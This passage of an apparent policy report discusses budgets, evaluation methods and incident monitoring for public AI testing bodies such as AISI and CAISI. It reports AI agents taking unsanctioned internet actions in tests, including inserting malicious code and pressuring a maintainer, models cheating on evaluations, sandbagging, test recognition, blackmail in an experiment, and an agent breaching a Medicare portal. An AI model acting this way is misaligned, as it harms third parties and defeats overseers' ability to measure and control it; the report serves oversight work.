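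The bills and estimates cover a tenfold range:

| Source of the figure | Yearly amount | Total | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | $27 million | Congress has not decided |
| H.R. 9363, approved by the House Science Committee | $20 million | $120 million, 2027–2032 | Authorisation only |
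| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | $600 million, if for the same six years | Withdrawn |
| June discussion draft | $100 million | $300 million, 2027–2029 | Never introduced in full |
| IFP's "limited" center | $26 million | No period | Think-tank estimate |
| IFP's "equipped" center | $84 million | No period | Think-tank estimate |

H.R. 9363 would authorise less for fiscal 2027 than the president has requested. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorised, but opponents of a larger budget could cite the bill's figure. The sponsors could avoid this by raising the figure above the request or by authorising "such sums as are necessary".

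At its June meeting, the House Science Committee also added to the center's work standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their answers, and assessment of AI that carries out AI research by itself, according to the committee's official record. All three additions passed by voice vote, but the committee did not raise the sum it would authorise.

In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than twenty other organisations asked House appropriators to increase NIST's AI funding (ARI, 2026). The signatories included a software industry association, the business software company Workday and IFP. Their letter did not name a sum, but IFP has published the only detailed costing among these proposals.

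IFP calculated the staff each of CAISI's tasks would need. IFP's equipped center would spend $24.6 million on developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million on running tests and monitoring the field, $10.2 million on sharing results and working with industry, and $3.5 million on bringing experts into government. Support staff, overheads, computing and contracts bring the total to $84 million.

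I think IFP is wrong to expect most tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which would let the people who build them move on to running them. The SuperGLUE benchmark lasted eighteen months, and if tests of dangerous capabilities become outdated about as quickly, the builders will have to keep building new ones and $84 million will not cover everything on IFP's list.

### Britain's budget

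In October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI another £120 million (about $161 million) for testing new systems, research on risks and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify how many years the money covers, which greatly affects AISI's annual budget. If AISI's existing £240 million runs for the same four years as the wider AI package, it comes to £60 million a year. The extra money would raise this to £90 million a year if spread over all four years, or to £120 million a year for two years if spent over two.

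Britain spends far more than the United States. IFP calculates that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. I don't think this is a useful target, because a good test of whether a model can write a computer virus costs about the same to build in a small country as in a large one. It is more informative to compare IFP's own figure of $84 million with AISI's £60 million a year, which is close to it at current exchange rates.

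Headline totals can also overstate how much goes to AI safety. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, of which AISI's £120 million is about a sixth. Most of the other security money is for using AI to defend against other threats, with £165 million for a biosecurity programme and £130 million for two cybersecurity schemes. These may be well worth funding, but they would do little to help a regulator judge whether a new model is dangerous.

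### A budget from the bottom up

The following budget is for a small public body that tests advanced models. The assumptions are deliberately simple so that a drafter can replace them:

- **Technical staff** cost $450,000 a year each. This is a $250,000 salary multiplied by 1.8, the ratio IFP uses to cover benefits, ordinary offices and administration. IFP itself assumes a salary of $195,200 and a total of about $350,000.
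- **Support staff** cost $200,000 each, with one for every eight technical staff. IFP's range is one for every six to ten.
- **Computing and model access** cost $100,000 per technical post. IFP's method gives only about $30,000, which seems too low for testing agents that work for hours on each task and need many repeated runs.
- **Secure premises** cost $1.5 million, $2 million or $6 million a year, depending on the size of the body. These are guesses, and the cost of a first building could be much higher.
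- **Grants and contracts** get whatever is left, which is roughly a tenth.

To estimate how much testing a given number of staff can do, we assume that seven people can build and update the tests for one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, and that four people need twenty working days to test one model before release. Evaluators get at least that long under METR's list for the EU code.

| | $10 million | $20 million | $100 million |
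|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 13 ($5.85m) | 28 ($12.6m) | 144 ($64.8m) |
| Support staff | 2 ($0.4m) | 4 ($0.8m) | 18 ($3.6m) |
| Computing and model access | $1.3m | $2.8m | $14.4m |
| Secure premises | $1.5m | $2.0m | $6.0m |
| Grants and contracts | $0.95m | $1.8m | $11.2m |
| Kinds of danger with a full team | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Models it can test at the same time | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Technical staff left for other work | 2 | 2 | 47 |

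Ten million dollars pays for a competent team to test AI models for one danger. The team could test about 11 models a year if developers released them at convenient intervals, but they don't, and when two companies release models in the same month, the team has to choose one. A testing body with this budget would do best to concentrate on either cyberattacks or biological weapons and use tests developed abroad for other dangers.

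At $20 million the body can cover both of those dangers and handle a busy month, but it still has almost nobody to run an incident register or write standards. This is the amount in H.R. 9363, which gives CAISI eight duties before the committee's additions. The bill's cap of 15 technical experts would also limit hiring. The $10 million body stays within the cap, but the $20 million body needs 28 technical people, and some of them would have to be hired through the ordinary civil-service process at lower pay.

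With a hundred million dollars, the body would probably use fewer than seven danger teams and enlarge those with the hardest work, such as the team looking for models that deliberately underperform in tests. The 47 other specialists could monitor incidents, check developers' own results and help regulators. No new body could hire 144 good people in its first year, so a legislature that provides the full sum immediately should let the body keep any unspent money.

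Higher computing costs would hurt the smallest version most. If computing cost $300,000 per technical post instead of $100,000, the $10 million body would shrink from 13 technical staff to nine or ten. IFP's lower salaries would raise the number from 13 to 16, provided suitable people accepted the jobs.

### How long the money lasts

When a testing body closes for a year, its staff leave, and users abandon a register that closes. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a public catalogue of known software flaws, came close to closing. It gives each flaw a number so that a bank, its software supplier and a security researcher can be sure they are discussing the same one. The US government pays for it through CISA, and the non-profit MITRE runs it.

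On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months just before it expired, and the catalogue kept running. Companies around the world learned that a system they used every day depended on one contract with one agency. Members of the board announced a separate CVE Foundation, intended to end the programme's reliance on a single government sponsor.

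More than a year later, in June 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that lawmakers planned to remedy this by writing CISA's role into law through the yearly defence bill. The proposed register of AI flaws would put NIST in a similar position, but its drafters can deal with the problem before anyone depends on the register.

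**Multi-year money** protects against a late or deadlocked budget. The discussion draft would provide it for CAISI by making appropriated sums available until spent. The center could then sign a two-year lease on computing, or offer an engineer a job in November without waiting for Congress. But Congress would still have to appropriate each year's $100 million, and it can cancel unspent money. The draft's three-year sunset could also leave the center with money but no legal authority to operate.

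**A legal mandate** protects against an official who loses interest. If the law requires an agency to keep a register running, the agency's head cannot quietly close it to save money. However, a mandate does not provide funding. Even with a clear duty to maintain the CVE catalogue, CISA could still have missed the contract date, although its lawyers would probably have become concerned sooner.

Having **several funders** protects a project if one of them leaves. Britain's Alignment Project could survive the loss of any single partner, at least on a smaller scale. The EPIC Act, a bill that IFP supports, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for some of NIST's work. Shared funding suits research and training, but it suits a regulator's core tests less well, because each funder may expect the others to pay for routine maintenance, and some of the likeliest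 donors are the companies being tested. Splitting a register can also make it harder to use. If Europe and America each run a catalogue with its own numbering, a company has to check both and work out which entries match.

None of these three protections deals directly with the problem in April 2025, when the decision to renew came on the last possible day. To fix this, the contract should require the agency to announce at least six months before the end date whether it will renew, and require the contractor to keep the service running and hand over all the data if somebody else takes over. These terms cost almost nothing, and I would put them in any law that funds an outside body to run a register or an alert system.

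The policy tools need funding for different lengths of time. A register needs permanent legal status and a small guaranteed budget, because its value grows with the number of people who use it. A testing institute needs staff on long contracts, but its list of tests should change every year. Grant programmes can end after three or four years as long as the state honours the awards it has made. A prize needs no long-term budget until somebody wins it and the winning tool needs a maintainer.

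## Building tests for advanced models

A testing body has to turn a danger named in a law into test results that officials can act on. Cyberattacks are the best example because AISI has published detailed accounts of how it tests for them. The same steps apply to biological weapons and loss of control, though those tests are harder to score.

### Turning a harm into tasks

The staff start by choosing a question narrow enough to test. One of AISI's questions is whether a model can take over a company's network by itself once it has a way in. "Can this model carry out cyberattacks?" would be too broad, because an attack can be anything from sending a fraudulent email to shutting down a power station.

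Some laws focus more on how much a model helps a person. SB 53, for example, covers expert-level assistance in making a biological weapon. Testers call this help "uplift" and measure it by giving the same task to people with the model and people without it, then comparing the results. CAISI, which by October 2026 was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is still working out good practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027.

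The staff then write tasks. AISI has narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing a specific skill. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters (the flag). AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. A model might have every skill the range requires but lose track of what it is doing partway through, and the narrow tasks would not reveal this.

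Someone should solve each task by the intended route before any model tries it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

### Inspect

AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, which it released in 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change the software. According to BTW Media's *Inspect UK safety institute releases AI safety toolset*, Inspect has three parts: data sets, solvers and scorers. For a capture-the-flag challenge they work roughly like this:

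1. The data set holds the instructions for each task and the correct flag.
2. The solver gives the model the instructions and some tools, runs the commands it chooses, and returns the output. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.
3. The scorer compares the submitted answer with the correct flag.

Inspect also logs the run, so a tester can later see how the model reached its answer. Because the parts are separate, the tester can change the model and keep everything else the same.

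AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, describes what else a new institute needs: isolated machines for untrusted code, a way to audit and control the cost of calls to developers' models, a platform for researchers to work on, and enough computing power to host the largest downloadable models. AISI says every serious testing team tends to build these from scratch. A budget that pays only for people to write tests will therefore run short early on.

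Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things, gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months. METR has built its cloud testing platform on Inspect, and CAISI has used Inspect's built-in agent in its evaluations. More than 240 people have contributed code to it, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that Inspect could become the standard tool for public bodies, assurance firms and developers if the government keeps supporting it.

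Giving Inspect away helps oversight in ways that selling it would not. If AISI reports that a model broke into a network, another institute can run the same task with the same settings, and the developer can dispute a particular step in the log. Outsiders can also check the code for mistakes, a benefit that OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) emphasises. The main drawback is that a bug in shared software could distort everyone's results at once. Inspect also needs permanent maintenance, which a government should fund as it would fund a public register.

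### Keeping the test contained

AISI's worst accident so far happened during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used invented online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

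AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which was common practice. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI's general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

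AISI is now adding tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and more checks that tasks are solvable. It has also built a test for this kind of attack. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

American agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) addresses evaluators as well as developers, and recommends that they check their containment before restarting an agent and notify the government. A law that creates a public testing body should require it to do both, because the body can itself cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

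### Getting the model's best performance

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers stopped it too soon. Testers usually limit a run by tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

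The number of tokens a model can use in a test can greatly affect the headline result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before the best models' success rate drops below 80%. The estimate is roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A law that sets a limit on a test score therefore has to specify the token budget or who will set it. Otherwise a developer could stay under the limit by testing with a small budget.

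A score that is still rising when the token budget runs out is a sign of a weak attempt. AISI's remedy is to test at several budgets and publish the whole curve, so readers can see whether the score has levelled off. More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because models cannot check their medical advice the way they can check whether an exploit works.

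Testers also have to give the model suitable tools and ask the developer to turn off filters that would block the task, because an attacker may later find a way around them. A test with the filters on instead measures how well the safeguards work. A good report gives the two results separately.

### Repeating and scoring

Models perform differently from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each task. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. A later version finished in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With ten attempts each, two equally good models would quite often differ by that much, so the difference may be due to chance. The average number of steps completed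 is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

Testers can save money by stopping a test once the result is precise enough. AISI's free tool for this, optstop, cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in trials on public benchmarks without noticeably changing the scores. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

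Flags are easy to score because they either match or don't, but a model can get the right flag by cheating. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

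AISI uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff read transcripts before it publishes capability results. CAISI has built a similar search tool. This work takes time that evaluators may not have before a release. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scoring is much harder when the answer is a plan for growing a virus. Specialists have to write a marking scheme and either grade the answers themselves or check that an automatic grader agrees with them.

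### Three government evaluations

In April 2026, AISI tested one danger of Mythos Preview in depth, its cyber capabilities. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

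The ranges had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. It urged organisations to maintain basic security, such as updates and access controls, and planned harder ranges with active defences. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a range score as a forecast of damage, which also depends on who gets access to the model and what they attack.

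CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, was much broader, with nine benchmarks in five fields. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results first, to make sure it was running the model properly.

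CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

The comparison also illustrates why a public body needs secret tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, they scored 44% and 60%. A buyer who saw only the public result would have thought the two models were nearly equal. The wider gap on PortBench does not prove that DeepSeek trained on public questions, because some of it may arise from PortBench being harder.

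In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

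The institutes published this on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. Defenders got a short warning, but the result did not oblige Moonshot to delay the release or improve its safeguards. The findings were preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

### How many runs a safety claim needs

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards against requests for weapons advice fail less than once in a thousand attempts. A testing body makes n attempts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

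(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To bound the failure rate at 0.1%, the body needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. The table assumes that each run costs $10, which is AISI's average for cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. It also assumes that a person takes ten minutes to read each transcript, which is a guess.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs with no failure | Computing cost | Reading time |
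|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | $300 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 300 | $3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $30,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $300,000 | 5,000 hours |

Computing for the 0.1% bound is cheap for a national institute, and would stay below $180,000 even if every run cost as much as AISI's most expensive one. Reading the runs would cost more. If a technical employee costs $450,000 a year and works 1,800 hours, 500 hours of reading cost $125,000. Automatic screening can reduce this, but the bound is meaningless if the screener misses failures, so staff still have to read a random sample of the runs it clears.

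One failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, and the body would need about 4,700 runs in total, with no other failures, to bring it back to 0.1%.

The bound applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. If the 3,000 runs are 30 requests repeated 100 times each, they give strong evidence about those 30 requests and much weaker evidence about others. Even if the 30 are a random sample of everything users might ask, the safeguards could fail on nearly 10% of other requests. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's statistical guidance makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

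Real users may also behave differently from the testers. Suppose 99% of them ask in ways the test covered, where the safeguards never fail, and 1% use a new trick that works 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.2%, twice the bound, and all of the failures involve the people trying hardest to get past the safeguards. Even at a 0.1% failure rate, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A testing body should therefore spend part of its budget on specialists who look for new tricks, and report their findings separately from the bound.

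### Secrecy, staffing and breadth

A testing body can publish its methods and keep its questions secret, as in the redraft of Article 58. It can also publish retired tasks and let a foreign institute run the current ones. AISI and CAISI did much of this with Kimi K3, using a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University alongside the range.

Contractors are useful for specialised tasks and for a second opinion. AISI's study of token budgets included separate private tasks from the company Irregular, and both sets showed the same pattern, which makes the finding more convincing. AISI has also offered bounties for new evaluations. But a contractor that keeps the solutions and source code can raise its price whenever the test needs an update, so the contract should give the public body both, along with the right to change them. The body's own staff should choose which harm to test for, run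 the final tests and interpret the results, because otherwise nobody in government can defend the results when a developer objects.

Broad tests help a body notice that a model has improved in a field nobody was watching, but the body needs in-depth tests to judge whether the improvement is dangerous. CAISI's overall score for DeepSeek V4 Pro is good for ranking the model, but not for determining whether the model could take over a company's network. A small body whose own staff cover only one or two dangers can get much of the breadth for free by using the ready-made evaluations for Inspect. A regulator without an AI laboratory could instead adapt a general method such as the four-stage framework in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), though it would still need specialists for weapons or cyberattacks.

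### Tests that wear out

In 2023, the best models managed only apprentice-level cyber tasks. In 2025, they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years of experience, according to AISI. The Last Ones test became outdated even faster. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. By the Kimi K3 assessment in July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

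A worn-out test gives nearly every strong model the same high score. In CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, for example, all four models scored between 93% and 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but between 41% and 78% on PortBench.

A testing body needs to write a harder test before the leading models can complete the current one. AISI is adding defenders, monitoring and incident response to its cyber ranges. A legislature could require the testing body to report when the best model it has tested passes, say, half the tasks in a set, and to have started on a replacement by then. Old tests are still useful for weaker models, since it is worth knowing when a downloadable model finishes The Last Ones, even if the leading models did so months earlier.

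A test can also stop being useful because its questions leak. Testers can spot a leak when a model does much better on the old questions than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. They should then retire the leaked questions and stop comparing new scores with earlier ones.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to look less capable. Models can learn a lot from a test environment. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment, not a regulatory sandbox) on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

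Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. The absence of such a remark is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed, because models often do not write down their reasons. AISI found, for example, that models frequently cheated without writing any reasoning about it. A better check is to run the same task twice, once with clues such as an institute's name or suspiciously tidy files and once without them. If the model behaves differently, testers should not rely on the results from the version with clues.

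Testers can make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested by building tasks from records of real work, removing identifying details and varying the set-up between runs. They also need separate checks for deliberate underperformance. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it in an exercise where one team hid the behaviour and another looked for it.

Realistic tests carry risks, as the July incident showed. AISI gave its agents a real internet connection partly to match the conditions of a human attacker, and still cannot say when the agents understood that their targets were real. A safer design copies the outside world inside the sandbox, with imitation websites and invented people, although the copy will contain some clues that it is not real.

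Highly artificial scenarios can show that a model is capable of a harmful behaviour, but not how often it happens. In an Anthropic experiment in which models resorted to blackmail, the researchers had closed off other options until the harmful one looked best. One of them told Transformer, for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, that the model could still have chosen to accept being replaced. To measure how often such behaviour happens, a regulator needs tests based on ordinary tasks, and eventually records from real use.

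## Building monitoring and early-warning systems

Officials cannot learn from pre-release tests what a model does once people use it, or what an agent does inside its developer's own network. Developers hold most of the evidence about this behavior, and victims and outside researchers hold some. A single odd event may mean little until someone compares it with a similar event elsewhere.

### From signal to action

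A warning system is a chain of five steps, and a failure at any one of them can make the others useless:

1. Someone collects signals, such as log entries, complaints and test results.
2. An analyst sorts them, merges duplicates and picks out those that need attention today.
3. A specialist verifies the serious ones, typically by checking logs or reproducing the fault.
4. The centre alerts people who can do something about it, such as another developer, a hospital or a foreign government.
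5. Those people act, for instance by repairing a server or withdrawing a model, and confirm that they have done so.

Laws are usually more specific about reviewing incident reports than about warning others. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. It may then pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, but it doesn't have to alert anyone, and the list doesn't include victims or foreign governments. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require more of authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification and tell the European Commission immediately. The Chinese scholars' drafts also give officials warning duties, but no budget for them.

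### Where the signals come from

Compulsory incident reports can give officials details that no outsider could get. The reports have to go to a public body, because companies will not send their worst failures to a competitor. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and will report only what the law's definition covers. Voluntary disclosure fills some of the gap, although the company decides what to include. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes one such release. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which the company lost control of its models. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

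Usage data shows how often something happens. A hundred reports of fraud is a high rate among a thousand users but a very low one among a billion, and only the developer knows the total number of users. The developer also has logs of what its agents did, but it cannot see harm that happens after the user closes the program, or what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers. Some monitors also analyse the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but AISI reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a weaker signal.

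Anyone can run a public incident database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, builds its AI Incidents Monitor from news coverage, which makes the database cheap and open, but it misses incidents that journalists haven't heard about. Its counts can also rise because newspapers are covering AI more. Such databases help developers too. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to watch incident databases, media reports and research papers for signs of problems with their models, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

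Researchers can report flaws before they cause harm. A researcher who finds that a certain type of document makes an agent leak passwords can warn every company that uses the agent. A neutral body is the natural host for a register of such reports. One of the House bills would give this job to NIST, which would suit it if its funding were more secure than the CVE catalogue's was in 2025. A flaw report doesn't show whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

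Trends in capability give the longest warning. AISI, for example, measures how long a cyber task models can complete, which gives defenders some idea of what attackers will soon be able to automate. A safety institute can take these measurements without seeing any user's data. However, the trends do not show whether anyone is using a capability to cause harm, so analysts would mainly use them to decide what to look for in the other four sources. If models start to complete a new kind of attack in tests, the centre can ask developers that week whether they have seen attempts at it.

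### Reporting deadlines

California and the EU both set shorter reporting deadlines for urgent incidents than for ordinary ones. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the EU deadlines. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity incidents comes from the Code of Practice.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer may amend its report |
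| Code of Practice (EU) | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | A complete report if the first was incomplete |

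The EU AI Act's *Article 73* had a start date of 2 August 2026 in the Act as first adopted.

All the deadlines in the table run from when the company learns of the incident. This is fair, since a company cannot report an incident it does not know about, but it gives a developer that rarely checks its logs an advantage over one that checks them daily. A reporting duty therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor.

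How a law defines an incident matters at least as much as how many days it allows for reporting one. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

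### The false-alarm problem

Developers use automatic detectors to search their logs because staff could not read them all. Suppose a developer handles 100 million sessions a day, one in a million of which is harmful, and its detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 harmful sessions, but it would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

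There are 100 harmful sessions, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900, which is about 100,000. An analyst who opens an alert at random has roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding anything wrong. In general, if a share π of sessions is harmful, and the detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alerts that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

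Catching the one remaining harmful session would barely change this result, because almost all the alerts come from harmless sessions. For half the alerts to be real, the share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

A second stage, in which a slower and more capable model rereads only the flagged sessions, is usually easier to build than a detector that good. Suppose this stage keeps 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. The staffing figures below assume that an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, works 1,800 hours and costs $200,000 a year.

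| | First stage only | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts per day | 99 | 94 |
| False alerts per day | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| Harmful sessions missed per day | 1 | 6 |
| Analysts needed | 3,380 | 37 |
| Yearly cost of analysts | $677 million | $7.4 million |

The second stage makes the job possible but misses five more sessions a day. If each rereading costs ten cents in computing, the second stage costs the developer about $10,000 a day, or $3.7 million a year. Rereading all 100 million sessions would cost $10 million a day, so the developer still needs the cheap first stage.

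These savings depend on the second model making different mistakes from the first. Both may wrongly flag a nurse who asks about poisons or a security engineer who asks about viruses. If the second stage let through 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, the developer would need about 340 analysts. Grouping alerts by account can help where planning a crime takes several sessions, but the nurse and the engineer will also trigger repeated alerts. Analysts therefore need a way to record that a user has a legitimate reason for asking.

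A government should be sceptical when a developer reports that its detector catches 99% of harmful sessions. Analysts read the alerts, so they can count false alarms, but they never see the harmful sessions that the detector missed. The usual remedy is to plant realistic test sessions and count how many the detector flags. Public money could pay for a secret set of test sessions for use across developers, so that a regulator could compare their detectors. Developers should pay for analysts to read the alerts, since that is part of running the product.

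### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The warning took about three months to get from the agent's logs to the prime minister's office.

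| Period | Length | State of the warning | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had the logs but had not recorded the breach | Live monitoring of internal agents |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team knew, and Australia did not | A legal deadline that covers this kind of incident |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials did not know | A staffed reporting desk and a rule on whom to tell |

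The longest delay was the weeks between the breach and its discovery, which came in OpenAI's retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. A monitoring tool might have, if it had blocked the agent or alerted an engineer when the agent began running commands on someone else's server. AISI's own accident in July exposed the same gap in monitoring.

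A legal duty to report would have helped most with the second delay. Counting from 12 August, a five-day limit like the one in the EU Code would have required OpenAI to tell Australia by 17 August, 24 days before the email. SB 53's 15-day limit would have saved two weeks, but on the published facts the breach was not a critical safety incident under that law, because no one was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, nobody stole the model, and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI. Any report would also have gone to California, which has no duty to pass it on. OpenAI was asking California for a stronger law by 24 August, more than two weeks before it told Australia about the breach.

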